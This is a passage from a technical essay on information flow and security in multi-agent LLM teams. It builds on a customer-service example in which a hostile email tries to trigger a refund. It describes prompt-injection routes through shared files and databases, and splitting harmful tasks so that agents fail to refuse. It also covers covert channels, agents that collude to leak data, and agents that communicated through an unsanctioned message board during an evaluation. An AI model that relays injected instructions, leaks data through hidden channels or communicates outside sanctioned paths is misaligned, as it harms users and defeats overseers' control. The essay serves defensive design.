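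The main test used 200 scenarios with each of three small models. To measure leakage, five attack programs guessed a private fact, first from the team's final output alone and then with its internal messages as well. When agents shared everything, the internal messages raised the best attacker's accuracy by 32.6 percentage points. With MNC, they raised it by 3.5 points. Task success also rose with MNC, from 37.3% to 56.7%, perhaps because small models plan better from short messages.

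A control that always sent the shortest sufficient message also held the gain to 3.5 points, so shorter messages probably explain most of the privacy benefit. The contract matters after delivery, because when nothing enforced its limits on the same text, 99.9% of forbidden uses went through, compared with 0.4% under MNC. An ordinary monitor that checked uses without shortening the messages let through 0.8%.

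Ogundoyin and Ikram examined about 173,000 pairs of agents and found none that could combine what they knew to work out a protected fact neither had been told. This is compatible with the results above, because Xu and colleagues measured whether hints improve a guess, which is a much easier standard to meet than recovering the fact itself.

MNC works less well when the private details are part of the task. On 400 such tasks, sharing everything succeeded 86.5% of the time and exposed forbidden information in 58.4% of cases. MNC cut exposure to 4.2%, but success fell to 68.4%. A version that also tracked earlier disclosures and could hand the private part of the work to a trusted broker succeeded in 80.4% of cases and exposed information in 1.6%. It used the broker in 41.6% of cases, so the company would have to trust the broker with a great deal of private data.

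### Messages with no free text

A fixed-format message has set fields and permitted values, with no room for prose. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) uses such messages between an agent that reads untrusted text and a more powerful agent that acts. The reading agent may send only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values, and choices from a list the developer wrote beforehand, so an attacker can't write an instruction in the message.

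In three example systems, the agents receive only restricted types of data. A shopping agent receives two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review instead of the review itself. A calendar agent receives meeting times from a fixed set. A bug-fixing agent receives file numbers, line numbers and bug categories. The success rate of injected instructions fell to zero in all three. Developers must also cap the length of any list, because a long enough series of numbers could encode text.

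False information can still pass through a permitted channel. For example, a fake review can give a bad product a score of 10. Jacob and colleagues treat such deception as out of scope, but their shopping agent uses the median score, which limits the effect of one fake review.

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, filter messages about travel, property and insurance between a personal assistant and other companies' agents. A language model converts each incoming message into fields, and ordinary code removes anything the format doesn't allow. Because a hotel name could contain an instruction, the assistant sees only labels such as "hotel_1". A second filter makes outgoing personal data less precise, for example by replacing a home address with the area around a city.

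On a benchmark of 864 attacks, the two filters reduced the success rate with GPT-5 from 84% to 10% for attacks on privacy and from 60% to 3% for attempts to manipulate the assistant. The code can check that a price is a number, but not that it is the real price.

### Giving the customer-service team its refunds back

The second list ended email refunds by closing Reader→Planner. The company can now restore that channel for messages with only two fields:

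| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Order number | Eight digits |
| Request | Refund, delivery status, address change, or other |

There are 10⁸ × 4 = 400 million possible messages, so each carries at most log₂(400,000,000), or about 28.6 bits. That is enough to encode six letters, if Planner had some reason to decode them. Software could lower the limit by rejecting order numbers that don't match an open order. With 50,000 open orders, the limit would be about 17.6 bits. The company should also allow only one such message per email, or a hijacked Reader could send a long text in pieces.

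Refunds work again. When a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken, Reader sends Planner the order number and the word "refund". Planner asks Records for the price and delivery status, then asks Payments for the refund. If the email also contains the attacker's instruction to refund $900, Reader has no field in which to pass it on, and the refund amount comes from the company's own records.

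The company should also limit Records' messages to Planner to fields such as price, date and status. If the framework returns replies automatically, the company should limit Reader's reply to the two-field message and Writer's to a fixed acknowledgement.

A false request can still reach Planner as a valid message. A dishonest customer can claim that a parcel never came, or a hostile email can make Reader report somebody else's order number. Payments therefore needs its own limits, such as refunding each order only once, for no more than its price, and only to the card that paid. With these limits, a stranger who names another customer's order gets no money, though the company may still lose money.

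The new list has eight channels and 16 reachable pairs, as many pairs as the first list. Reader can again influence all five teammates, but it can now influence Planner only by choosing among permitted values. A count of reachable pairs doesn't show this difference, so the company should record the permitted format next to each channel.

Fixed formats are less reliable for keeping secrets than for stopping instructions. An eight-digit order number field can carry a date of birth unless the software checks that the order exists. Even a true-or-false field can be highly sensitive if it records whether someone has a criminal conviction. Writer also has to reply in prose and still reads outside emails, so the best protection there is to give it little to reveal, by limiting the Planner→Writer channel to the status and delivery date of the order in question.

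### Links that carry no text

Filters and format checks need messages that software can read. Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied teams of agents that communicate without text. A small trained component, the link, converts the numbers inside one model into input for the next, which avoids writing a message and reading it again. In three test teams of small models, this reduced token use by 30 to 53% and running time by 20 to 60%.

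It also made the teams less safe, even though the researchers trained the links only on harmless material and left the models unchanged. The two-agent team's score for complying with harmful requests rose from 4.4 to 31.1 out of 100. Retraining the compromised links to favour safe behaviour substantially reduced harmful compliance, again without changing the models.

A channel list can still forbid such a link. If the list permits it, RECONS has no words to search and a format check has no fields to compare. The company would have to test the whole team's behaviour instead, and repeat the tests each time it retrained a link.

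## Which paths between agents does a channel list miss?

The company lets Reader send Planner only an order number and one of four requests. Suppose both agents can also open a notes file that the company keeps for long cases. Reader can copy a whole email into the file, and Planner can read it there. Neither the channel list nor the format check blocks this, because no message has passed between the agents.

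A channel list can miss paths through shared memory, databases, tool results, logs and shared services. Text that one agent leaves in any of these can end up in another agent's prompt.

### The notes file as a node

The effect is easiest to see on the second list, which has no channel from Reader to Planner. We can draw the file as an extra node, with an edge from each agent that can write to it and an edge to each agent that can read it. The route Reader→notes→Planner→Payments then appears in the graph.

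| | Second list alone | Reader and Planner share the file | All six agents share the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared channels | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Agents within Reader's reach | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Reachable ordered pairs of agents | 13 | 16 | 30 |

A single file shared by two agents returns the team to the 16 pairs of the first list. If all six agents can read and write that file, the team is as connected as it was under open communication.

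In the earlier probability model, each agent accepts a hostile instruction with probability 0.5. A file can't reject an instruction, so only Planner and Payments can stop it, and it gets through with probability 0.25. The note also stays in the file. If Planner reads it during three different cases, and the outcomes are independent, the probability that the instruction gets through at least once rises to 1 − 0.75³, or about 0.58.

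Direction matters for a shared file as it does for messages. If Planner can only write to the file and Reader can only read it, the file adds no new reachable pair, because Planner could already send messages to Reader.

### Paths through ordinary business systems

The customer database is a less obvious path between agents than a notes file. Companies normally save each reply they send in the customer's record. If Mailer saves the replies and Records looks them up later, text can travel from Reader to Writer, Mailer, the database, Records, Planner and Payments. This raises the number of reachable pairs from 13 to 25. If the replies quote the customer's original email, the hostile instruction reaches Planner without any agent having obeyed it. Limiting Records' answers to fixed fields would stop the text at Records.

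The support mailbox is another path that a channel list misses. Mailer has no outgoing channels, but it can email the company's own support address, and Reader opens that mail. This creates a loop in which a self-copying message could circulate.

Some developers build such paths deliberately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes agents that coordinate through shared documents, code repositories, annotations and task queues instead of messages. Biologists call this stigmergy. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agent systems, also treats an agent's memory as both a data store and a path along which data moves.

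These paths are harder to police than messages because they often have no named recipient. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* monitored seven places, and only messages and memory reads identified a recipient. If an agent puts a fact in a log or a tool call, a filter that decides who may see the fact has little information about who will read it.

### Do agents use a store they don't know is shared?

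*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a store for intermediate results. Two of the agents each held half of one calculation, and neither could finish it alone. The instructions described the store as part of the agent's own workspace and never mentioned other agents.

In two independently built versions of the test, both agents got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version and 47 of 50 in the other. With private stores and an otherwise identical set-up, the agents never both got the right answer in either version. An agent read another agent's entry in 493 of the 501 runs where one was visible.

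The behaviour depended heavily on the prompt. With GPT-6 Astra, at least one agent read another's entry in all 50 runs when the instructions included "check your workspace again before submitting". Without that clause, this happened in one run of 50, in both versions. A company that finds no leakage through a shared store could find some after a small edit to its prompts.

The test made sharing easy, because the task supplied the names under which agents saved their results. It also doesn't show that the agents meant to communicate, since an agent may use a value without wondering who wrote it. Their intention hardly matters for a channel list, because the information crosses either way. According to the evaluator METR (2026), about 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board during an evaluation in July 2026, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

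Agents can also be less separated than they appear. Wu and colleagues examined common software for testing agents, which runs many trials side by side and treats them as independent. One system gave each trial its own container, an isolated environment for running programs, but the containers shared a network and the researchers could pass test markers between them. Another saved each trial's results under a different name, but in a workspace where one trial could overwrite another's results. A third used separate browser sessions but shared accounts on the same websites, so the sessions didn't separate the data stored there. A system that loaded fresh data for each trial did keep the data apart.

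### How much leaks where nobody looks

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how much private data moves inside a team of agents while the team's final answer appears to leak none. The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, including the 485 that *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* adapted. A typical scenario gives the agents 29 private fields, but the task needs only three. A scheduling task, for example, needs a patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis.

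The researchers ran each scenario on five models from 2024, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker, which produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs. They counted a leak whenever a field that the task didn't need appeared in the final output, a message or shared memory. They used text matching and a language-model judge to identify leaks.

| Where the researchers looked | Share of runs with a leak |
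|---|---|
| Final output, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final output, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% |
| Any of the three places, two agents | 68.9% |

The two-agent teams leaked less in their final outputs than single agents did, but more overall. In 2,076 runs, the messages or memory leaked but the final output did not. El Yagoubi and colleagues say that an audit of outputs alone therefore misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is a share of all runs. As a share of the runs that leaked, it is about 60%.

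Every run that leaked through memory also leaked through a message or the output. An auditor who checked only messages and outputs would therefore have flagged every leaking run, though perhaps not every leaked field. This overlap may reflect the two-agent design, in which the agents had reason to send anything they saved. Memory could matter more in a team that restricts messages.

"Leak" here includes oversharing between two agents of the same company, even if no outsider sees the data. Such oversharing violates the principle of data minimization, which is part of privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR, but it isn't a breach in the ordinary sense. It still adds risk, because a hijacked agent or careless logging could expose each extra copy. In a smaller test of 100 scenarios per model, agents put unneeded private data into tool inputs in 62 to 86% of cases, and into logs even more often.

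In one comparison without attacks, filtering the final output cut output leaks from 48% to 1%, but leaks within the team of agents stayed at 31%. A prototype that also filtered messages and memory writes cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4% in 120 scenarios. Task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly where the agents had a legitimate reason to share.

### The confinement problem

Computer scientists faced the same problem long before language models. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be certain that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner.

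Lampson lists several ways a program could leak data to its owner besides sending a message. The program can store the data and return it when the owner next runs the program, or write it to a file that the owner can open. It can encode information in the amount of its bill. If the system prevents two programs from using a file at once, the program can signal by opening and closing a file while another program checks whether the file is in use. It can also vary its load on the computer while the owner measures how much other programs slow down.

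Lampson sorted these leaks into storage, legitimate and covert channels, all of which have counterparts in the customer-service team:

| Kind | Lampson's example | In the customer-service team |
|---|---|---|
| Storage: one program writes, another reads | A file the owner can open | The notes file or the customer database |
| Legitimate: a permitted output also carries hidden information | The bill | An order number that encodes a date of birth |
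| Covert: something never meant to carry information does so | The load on the computer | How long Reader takes to acknowledge a request |

The simplest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson thought this impractical. A second rule allows a confined program to call untrusted programs if they are confined too. By the same logic, keeping Reader's text away from Payments also means controlling what Writer and Mailer do with that text.

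Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, but a customer could settle for limiting how much a channel carries. Restricting the form of the bill might cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. The company's two-field message limits the leak in the same way, to 28.6 bits. Slides from Purdue University summarize a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, who thought that designers could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels would slow the system unreasonably. Shared storage is therefore the place for most companies to start.

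### Separation kernels and noninterference

Rushby's *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (1981) starts from a system whose parts run on separate machines, joined only by the wires they need. A separation kernel is a small program that reproduces this arrangement on one computer. It should leave no channels "other than those explicitly provided", and the company wants the same from its channel list.

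Rushby observed that any channel in software is ultimately an object that one side can write and the other can read. This suggested testing for other channels by replacing the shared object with two copies, one for each side, and checking whether the two sides are then completely isolated. If they are, the object was their only channel. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, reported that this argument was subtly flawed, although the method for checking complete isolation had held up.

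The company can still use the idea to search for paths. It could give Reader and Planner separate copies of the notes file, block messages between them, put a test phrase in Reader's copy and then search Planner's prompts for it. Finding the phrase would prove that another path exists, but its absence wouldn't rule one out.

Noninterference states what isolation means without mentioning files or messages. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, say that one group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. In symbols, group G does not interfere with group G′ if

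out(w, u) = out(purge(w, G), u)

for every sequence of actions w and every user u in G′. Here out(w, u) is what u sees after the sequence, and purge(w, G) is the same sequence with all of G's actions deleted.

In the team, G is Reader and G′ is Payments. Reader doesn't interfere with Payments if, on every possible day, Payments would see exactly the same things if everything Reader did were deleted and the day were run again. The notes file fails this test as soon as one note leads Planner to request a refund. Even an error message can fail it. In Goguen and Meseguer's example, a file doesn't exist at the start, and a user must be isolated from everyone who could create it. The system must then always tell that user that the file doesn't exist, even after someone else creates it.

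This is too strict for a team that handles refunds by email, where Reader should influence Payments, but only through Planner. Rushby's 1992 report covers such cases with a directed graph. If the graph has edges from Reader to Planner and from Planner to Payments, but not from Reader to Payments, an action by Reader may affect Payments only if Planner acts in between. A channel list is a graph of this kind, so the definition makes precise what enforcing the list would mean.

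### What carries over to language models

These guarantees also apply to AI agents where they concern the software around the model. Lampson wanted to confine an arbitrary program. A separation kernel doesn't depend on the good behaviour of the programs it separates, so a working kernel confines a hijacked Reader as tightly as an uncompromised one.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of noninterference for a program that calls a language model. The guarantee holds for every agent written in the paper's small programming language. The proof uses a probabilistic definition of noninterference because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. It does not cover what an observer could learn from whether the program finishes.

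The guarantees don't cover the judgement of an agent in the middle. Rushby's 1981 paper describes an encryption device that has to let message headers bypass encryption. A simple component called a censor checks that only headers get through the bypass. Planner holds a similar position between Reader and Payments, but nobody can verify it the way an engineer could verify a censor. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) points out that trained agents generally have no complete specification of their behaviour. The company might prove that Reader can affect Payments only through Planner and still not know what Planner will pass on. The two-field format check is much closer to Rushby's censor than Planner is.

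Schroeder de Witt also argues that limiting how much information can leak no longer limits the harm. Unlike an ordinary program, a capable agent may work out which part of a record would be most damaging and use the whole channel to leak it. A single bit can reveal whether a customer has a particular diagnosis. The recipient must know which question the bit answers, but agents with enough common knowledge may settle on the same question without exchanging messages about it.

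The argument is theoretical and assumes that both agents are working against the company, a more demanding case than a hostile email. It applies mainly to secrets that fit in a few bits. Leaking a thousand customer records would still take a lot of capacity, so limiting a channel remains worthwhile against leaks of that size.

Goguen and Meseguer also left out what users infer from information they are allowed to have and what they learn outside the system. Both omissions matter more with language models, which are good at inference and already have a great deal of outside knowledge.

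### Declaring shared resources as channels

The practical remedy is to treat every shared resource as a set of channels. The company first lists everything that two or more agents can touch, including through tools, and records who can write to it and who can read it. For each resource X, software then generates the pairs

{(a, b) : agent a can write to X, agent b can read X, a ≠ b}

and compares them with the channel list. Any pair that isn't on the list is an undeclared path, which the company must either remove or declare. Where the list permits a pair only in a fixed format, the resource must enforce that format too. For the eight-channel list, the inventory might look like this:

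| Resource | Who writes | Who reads | Problem | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes file | Reader, Planner | Reader, Planner | Free text from Reader to Planner | Give each agent its own file |
| Customer database | Mailer, Payments | Records | Mailer→Records and Payments→Records | Archive replies elsewhere; declare Payments→Records for refund amounts and dates only |
| Support mailbox | Outsiders, Mailer | Reader | Mailer→Reader | Block Mailer from writing to company addresses |
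| Activity log | All six agents | Planner | Free text from every agent to Planner | Let only staff read the log |

Separate storage for each agent should be the default. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend it, along with separate entry names for each agent and logging of access. In one of their runs, two agents working on unrelated problems both saved an answer as "eighth_term", and the second overwrote the first. The first agent then read back the wrong number, though it noticed the error. Separate names prevent such accidents, but only access permissions keep a hijacked agent out of another agent's entries.

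If two agents must share a file, the company can often let one write and the other only read, but choosing which one should write is hard. *SPA* (2026), which applies information-flow rules to agents, combines Bell and LaPadula's secrecy rule with a rule from Kenneth Biba that keeps untrustworthy data from influencing actions that need trustworthy input. Because Planner holds customer data and Reader handles strangers' text, the secrecy rule allows writing only from Reader to Planner, while Biba's rule allows it only from Planner to Reader. Applied strictly, the two rules forbid the agents from sharing any file. A workable exception would be a file in which Planner can write only case numbers and which Reader can only read.

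The company should also check that reading is one-way. An agent that takes a task from a queue changes the queue, so it can signal to anyone who watches the queue's length. Lampson's remedy for the busy-file signal was to let the reader continue with a copy, so that the writer could not tell whether anyone was reading.

When storage must stay shared, Rushby's 1981 design has a dedicated file server manage it and gives the users no other connection. Only the server then needs to be trusted to keep them apart. In the customer-service team, the server could check every read and write against the inventory, as the broker checks messages against the channel list. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about shared mechanisms also applies to the server, so it should run no agents and only store and return files.

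## Do teams with fewer channels resist manipulation better?

Even after the company has removed or declared every path between its agents, a shorter channel list may not be safer than a longer one. Experiments only partly support the idea that fewer channels make a team safer, and in several of them the teams with the most channels were the hardest to manipulate.

This section distinguishes three threats. A malicious user openly gives the team a harmful task. Hostile text enters through one agent, as the customer's email did in the refund attack. A bad team member sends its colleagues false information because an attacker controls it or because it makes mistakes. The argument about reach concerns hostile text, but most of the experiments study malicious users and bad team members.

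### A user who asks for something harmful

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 designs on harmful tasks in three settings: 100 tasks in a web browser, 160 requests for malicious code and 44 tasks on a desktop computer. The attacker could write the request but couldn't change the agents or their software.

Part of the study compared a single agent with teams of four specialists. In the browser setting, for example, one specialist could only open pages, and the others could only fill in forms, scroll or click. The star added a coordinator, while the chain and the mesh had none. The table shows the share of harmful tasks each design completed with GPT-4o, listing the teams from fewest channels to most.

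| Design | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Chain | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Star | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Mesh | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

Misuse rates don't rise from the chain to the mesh in any of the three settings, as they would if extra channels made a team easier to misuse. The chain, which has the fewest channels, was the worst team for code and desktop tasks. The star was the worst for browser tasks but the best for the other two.

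Some of these gaps are small. On the desktop, the chain completed seven harmful tasks, the mesh six, the star four and the single agent two. In the browser, the mesh beat the single agent by only three tasks out of 100. The gap between star and mesh in the browser is much harder to attribute to chance, as is the gap between chain and star in code, where the chain completed 68 harmful tasks and the star 28.

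The desktop ranking also depends on what counts as harm. The table leaves out runs in which a team took some harmful steps but didn't finish the task. Including them raises the single agent's rate from 4.5% to 22.7%, the same as the chain's and higher than the star's 15.9%.

A general inability to complete tasks doesn't seem to explain why the browser mesh did little harm. The mesh at first completed 81% of legitimate tasks, compared with 97.6% for the star. When the researchers let all its agents see a shared history of the work, it also reached 97.6%, but its harmful completions rose only from 7% to 8%.

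### Newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models resisted much better. GPT-5.4, the most recent of the six models in the study, completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks and 1.2% of the code tasks in any design. Claude Sonnet 4, tested only in the browser, completed at most 7%. With rates this low, topology makes little practical difference.

Weaker models were more sensitive, but not always in the same way. Qwen3-VL completed 9% of harmful browser tasks alone, 37% in the star, and 20 to 21% in the chain and mesh. Llama 70B was about as bad in the mesh (36%) as in the star (35%), so it did not benefit from the mesh as GPT-4o did.

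Desktop tasks were the exception to GPT-5.4's good record. Working alone, it completed 11.4% of the harmful ones, compared with 15.9% when a coordinator handed its plan to a single executor. Hagag and colleagues suggest that harm is harder to recognize in clicks and keystrokes than in code. The chain was also the worst of the three specialist teams on the desktop with all three models tested there, though only by a few tasks each time. This is modest evidence against the idea that fewer channels are safer.

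### Can an agent recognize harm from a fragment?

The proposed explanation is that an agent seeing only part of a task may lack the context to tell what the task is for.

Suppose a dishonest employee asks the customer-service team to trick customers into giving up their passwords. Planner asks Records for a list of addresses, asks Writer for a short notice telling customers to confirm their login details, and has Mailer send it. Records and Mailer see nothing unusual, and Writer sees a notice much like those real companies send. An agent given the whole request would be more likely to refuse.

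Several results fit this explanation. When a GPT-4o coordinator passed its browser plan to one executor, the pair completed 5% of the harmful tasks. When it divided the work between two specialists, the team completed 38%. Both teams were stars, so the division of work mattered more than the shape. In the mesh, where each agent could see the goal, the team refused 78% of harmful browser tasks at the planning stage, compared with 45% in the four-specialist star.

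The code chain passed work from a designer to a coder, a reviewer and a tester. It refused 8.1% of harmful requests at the planning stage, while a single agent refused 84.4%. A request for malware may look like ordinary engineering by the time it reaches the coder as a design document.

Missing context explains two other results less well. In the browser, planning refusals fell from 75% for a single agent to 45% for the star with four specialists. Missing context can't explain this drop, because the star's coordinator sees the whole request. Hagag and colleagues say that coordinators divide up tasks without judging whether the tasks are safe, which is a problem with the coordinator's role and perhaps with its prompt.

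Sharing memory should also have helped if context were all that was missing. The researchers gave every agent the full history of the team's actions, observations and reasoning, and measured how many harmful tasks GPT-4o completed:

| Team | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star, private memory | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Star, shared memory | 33% | 23.8% | 9.1% |
| Mesh, private memory | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |
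| Mesh, shared memory | 8% | 15.0% | 18.2% |

Only the mesh writing code became safer. Four of the other combinations became slightly worse and one did not change. These results don't rule out loss of context as the explanation, because a long record of clicks may not reveal a task's purpose as clearly as the user's own words. In an online summary, also titled *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, the researchers write that they cannot yet separate the effect of lost context from that of other differences between the settings.

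Even so, the argument is right that a strict channel list can keep Payments from noticing a problem, because it limits the information Payments receives. The company can reduce this drawback without adding channels by having the software attach the user's original request to each instruction or check each action against that request. Xu and colleagues tested the second method in *MasDrift*, and it reduced violations in all their set-ups. Any attached text must come from the person the team works for, because attaching the customer's email would deliver the hostile instruction to Payments.

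None of this refutes the argument about reach, because Hagag and colleagues tested only malicious users, not indirect prompt injection or hostile agents inside the team. Their attacker gave the harmful request to the team as its task, so the agents that had to carry it out had to receive some version of it, whatever the channel list. A channel list can still keep a stranger's email from reaching Payments.

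### Hostile text that enters at one agent

Judging by reach, the number of channels should matter less for hostile text than whether a route exists from the exposed agent to a dangerous one. *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies an attack that depends on such a route, although it also requires a tampered agent.

In their attack, the attacker puts a harmless-looking phrase in a user's request and hides a template in the instructions of one agent, which might come from an outside supplier. Neither is meant to do anything alone. The attack works when the part of the request containing the phrase reaches the tampered agent, where the phrase and template combine.

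The researchers tested this attack in a star, a chain and a directed acyclic graph (a network of one-way channels without loops). At first the attack seldom worked, and the most vulnerable topology depended on the model. After they tuned the routing and the placement of both halves, it worked much more often in all three. The differences between topologies narrowed but did not disappear, and no topology was consistently the safest.

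This fits the argument about reach, because the phrase could reach the tampered agent in all three topologies. But it is weak evidence for ranking the topologies. The researchers simulated the routing with a formula, and their tuning included how strongly the phrase pulled a request towards the tampered agent, which a real attacker might not control. They also counted an attack as successful when a marker appeared in the agent's output, so they did not measure actual harm.

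The study's filter results are a better reason to restrict channels than its topology results. Filters such as Llama Guard, which check messages for harmful content, caught far fewer attacks after the tuning, because neither half looks malicious on its own. A channel list can keep the halves apart even if neither is detected. Under the company's eight-channel list, a phrase hidden in an email could reach Reader, Writer and Mailer, but not a tampered Payments agent, because Reader can't send Planner free text.

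Lee and Tiwari's tests with partial message histories also suggest that restricting what agents receive helps, though how much it helps depends on the model and the attack.

### One bad member in a team

Extra channels can help against a bad team member, because they let agents compare what they hear. Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues tested this in *Corrupting Ties* (2026) with teams of five agents. All five predicted the answer to the same question about a person, such as whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year or would return to hospital.

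The researchers replaced some agents' answers with openly sexist ones: yes for every man and no for every woman, with a matching justification. They then counted how often later decisions changed compared with an undisturbed run. The models were fairly small and came from the Qwen and Gemma families.

Corrupted agents affected chains and rings the most. With Qwen3-8B, corrupting the first agent in a chain changed about 25% of the second agent's decisions, and corrupting the second changed 32% of the third's. In a mesh, corrupting one, two or three of the five agents had little effect, and corrupting four changed an average of 12% of later decisions. A slightly sparser network, in which each agent received messages from three others, resisted corruption about as well as the mesh.

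The mesh had another advantage besides its channels. Each of its agents answered before seeing anyone else's answer, while every agent in the chain after the first had already read its predecessor's. Chataigner and colleagues list independent first decisions as a possible safeguard, which a company could add to a team with few channels.

The researchers also replaced an agent's answer only once and then let the agent behave normally, so the test resembles a single mistake more than a determined attack. Some models reacted against the sexist answers. In chains, Gemma-4-26B changed many decisions, but mostly away from the bias.

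One result from the ring shows that relaying bad information can make it more effective. When the last agent sent the sexist answer directly to the first, about 14% of the first agent's final decisions changed. When the answer started one agent further back and the last agent passed on its own version, 28% changed. The researchers suggest that the first agent could recognize open sexism but not a paraphrase of it. In a chain, every message after the first step passes through such a relay.

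### An older result that points the other way

The claim that fewer channels are safer owes much to Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NetSafe*. They put one hostile agent in a team of six running on GPT-4o-mini and had the team answer questions over ten rounds. The hostile agent argued for false answers throughout. On a set of 153 factual statements, the other five agents began with about 94% accuracy and ended as follows:

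| Topology | Hostile agent's position | Final accuracy of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | One end | 84.2% |
| Mesh | All positions are alike | 80.4% |
| Ring | All positions are alike | 78.2% |
| Tree | The root | 75.0% |
| Star with the outer agents joined in a ring | The hub | 66.8% |

Yu and colleagues concluded that less connected teams tend to be safer. Their results don't support this very well, since the mesh has the most channels and came second. The mesh also beat the star and the tree on the other two sets of questions, which covered common sense and mathematics.

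The ranking probably reflects the attacker's position at least as much as the number of channels. The positions in the table are inferred from the hostile agent's published centrality scores. The attacker was at one end of the chain, the least influential place, but at the root of the tree and the hub of the star. The star's published efficiency score of 0.833 also shows that it wasn't a plain star, which would score 0.667 with six agents. The published score matches a hub surrounded by a ring.

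A mesh tolerates one attacker better than several, because comparing neighbours is useful only while enough of them are honest. Its accuracy in mathematics fell from 89% with no attackers to 44% with five. Among the other topologies, the chain was the most accurate in five of six cases as the number of attackers grew.

Huang and colleagues (2024) also did early work on malicious agents, including those in hierarchical teams. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) cites their study and *NetSafe* for the view that structure affects how fast a compromise spreads and how hard it is to contain. That conclusion is safer than a general preference for fewer channels, because a bad agent at the top of a hierarchy is a very different case from one at the bottom.

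### How many neighbours does an agent need?

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact account of when extra channels help. A Byzantine agent is one that may send wrong information, through error or malice. Lee and colleagues assume that each reliable agent has at most F Byzantine neighbours but doesn't know which they are.

Their method, Self-Anchored Consensus, has all the agents answer the same question. In each round, every agent does the following:

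1. It sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. It works through the question again and scores each neighbour's answer, as well as its own, from 0 to 1.
3. It finds the answers that scored below its own and discards the worst of them, up to a maximum of F.
4. It revises its answer using those that remain.

An agent that must tolerate F bad neighbours needs at least F + 1 neighbours, because with F or fewer it might discard everything it hears. It therefore needs at least two to tolerate one bad neighbour. An agent with one incoming channel has no other source to compare messages against. In the second list, Payments hears only from Planner, so it can accept or refuse Planner's requests but can't check them against another agent's.

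Giving each agent F + 1 neighbours is not enough, because a team can still split into groups whose members listen mostly to one another. Lee and colleagues therefore require the network to be r-robust, with r = F + 1. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside its group.

In a ring of six agents, every agent has two neighbours, but that may not be enough to tolerate one bad agent. If we cut the ring into two groups of three, the agents at the ends of each group have one neighbour in the other group, and the middle agent has none. The ring isn't 2-robust, because that would require at least one agent to have two. After each agent discards one answer, the two groups could end up using none of each other's answers and reach different conclusions.

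Stars, chains and trees are only 1-robust, so under this rule F = 0 and they can't tolerate even one bad neighbour. A mesh of n agents is ⌈n/2⌉-robust (rounding up), so a mesh of six can tolerate two. Lee and colleagues describe a construction that would let six agents tolerate one bad neighbour with nine two-way links. These use 18 of the 30 possible channels, compared with seven on the second list.

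### What happened with seven agents

Lee and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, CP-WBFT, in which agents state how confident they are and favour confident answers from teammates. The hostile agents always claimed complete confidence. Each team had seven agents, four of them running on a strong model. In the first two tests, two of the other three ran on a weaker model and one was hostile. In the third, all three were hostile. The table shows how often the majority answer was right after six rounds, with ranges across the networks.

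| Questions | Strong model | Hostile agents | Stated confidence | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 competition mathematics problems | GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 35–43% | 79–80% |
| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5 | 1 | 17–27% | 73–83% |
| HMMT 2025, a mathematics contest | GPT-5.6-sol | 3 | 10% | 93% |

Agents clearly did better when they judged answers themselves than when they trusted the senders' claims. There is much less evidence on how many channels a team needs, because all the seven-agent networks were dense, with at least 18 of the 21 possible two-way links. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether sparse teams do worse in practice.

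The attack was also fairly easy to spot because the hostile agents sent answers that a weaker model had given to unrelated questions. A plausible wrong answer would be harder to score correctly. The method can fail even without an attacker, since an agent that is overconfident in a wrong answer may give its neighbours' correct answers low scores and discard them.

In the contest test, the four strong agents, a majority of the seven, were right every time before they exchanged any messages, so an immediate vote would have been right 100% of the time. After six rounds of discussion, the majority was right 93% of the time. Self-Anchored Consensus limited the harm the hostile agents could do through discussion, but a team with no channels between its members and a simple program to count their votes would have done better. Discussion did help the weaker agents on the 100 mathematics problems,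 raising their accuracy by 4 to 13 percentage points.

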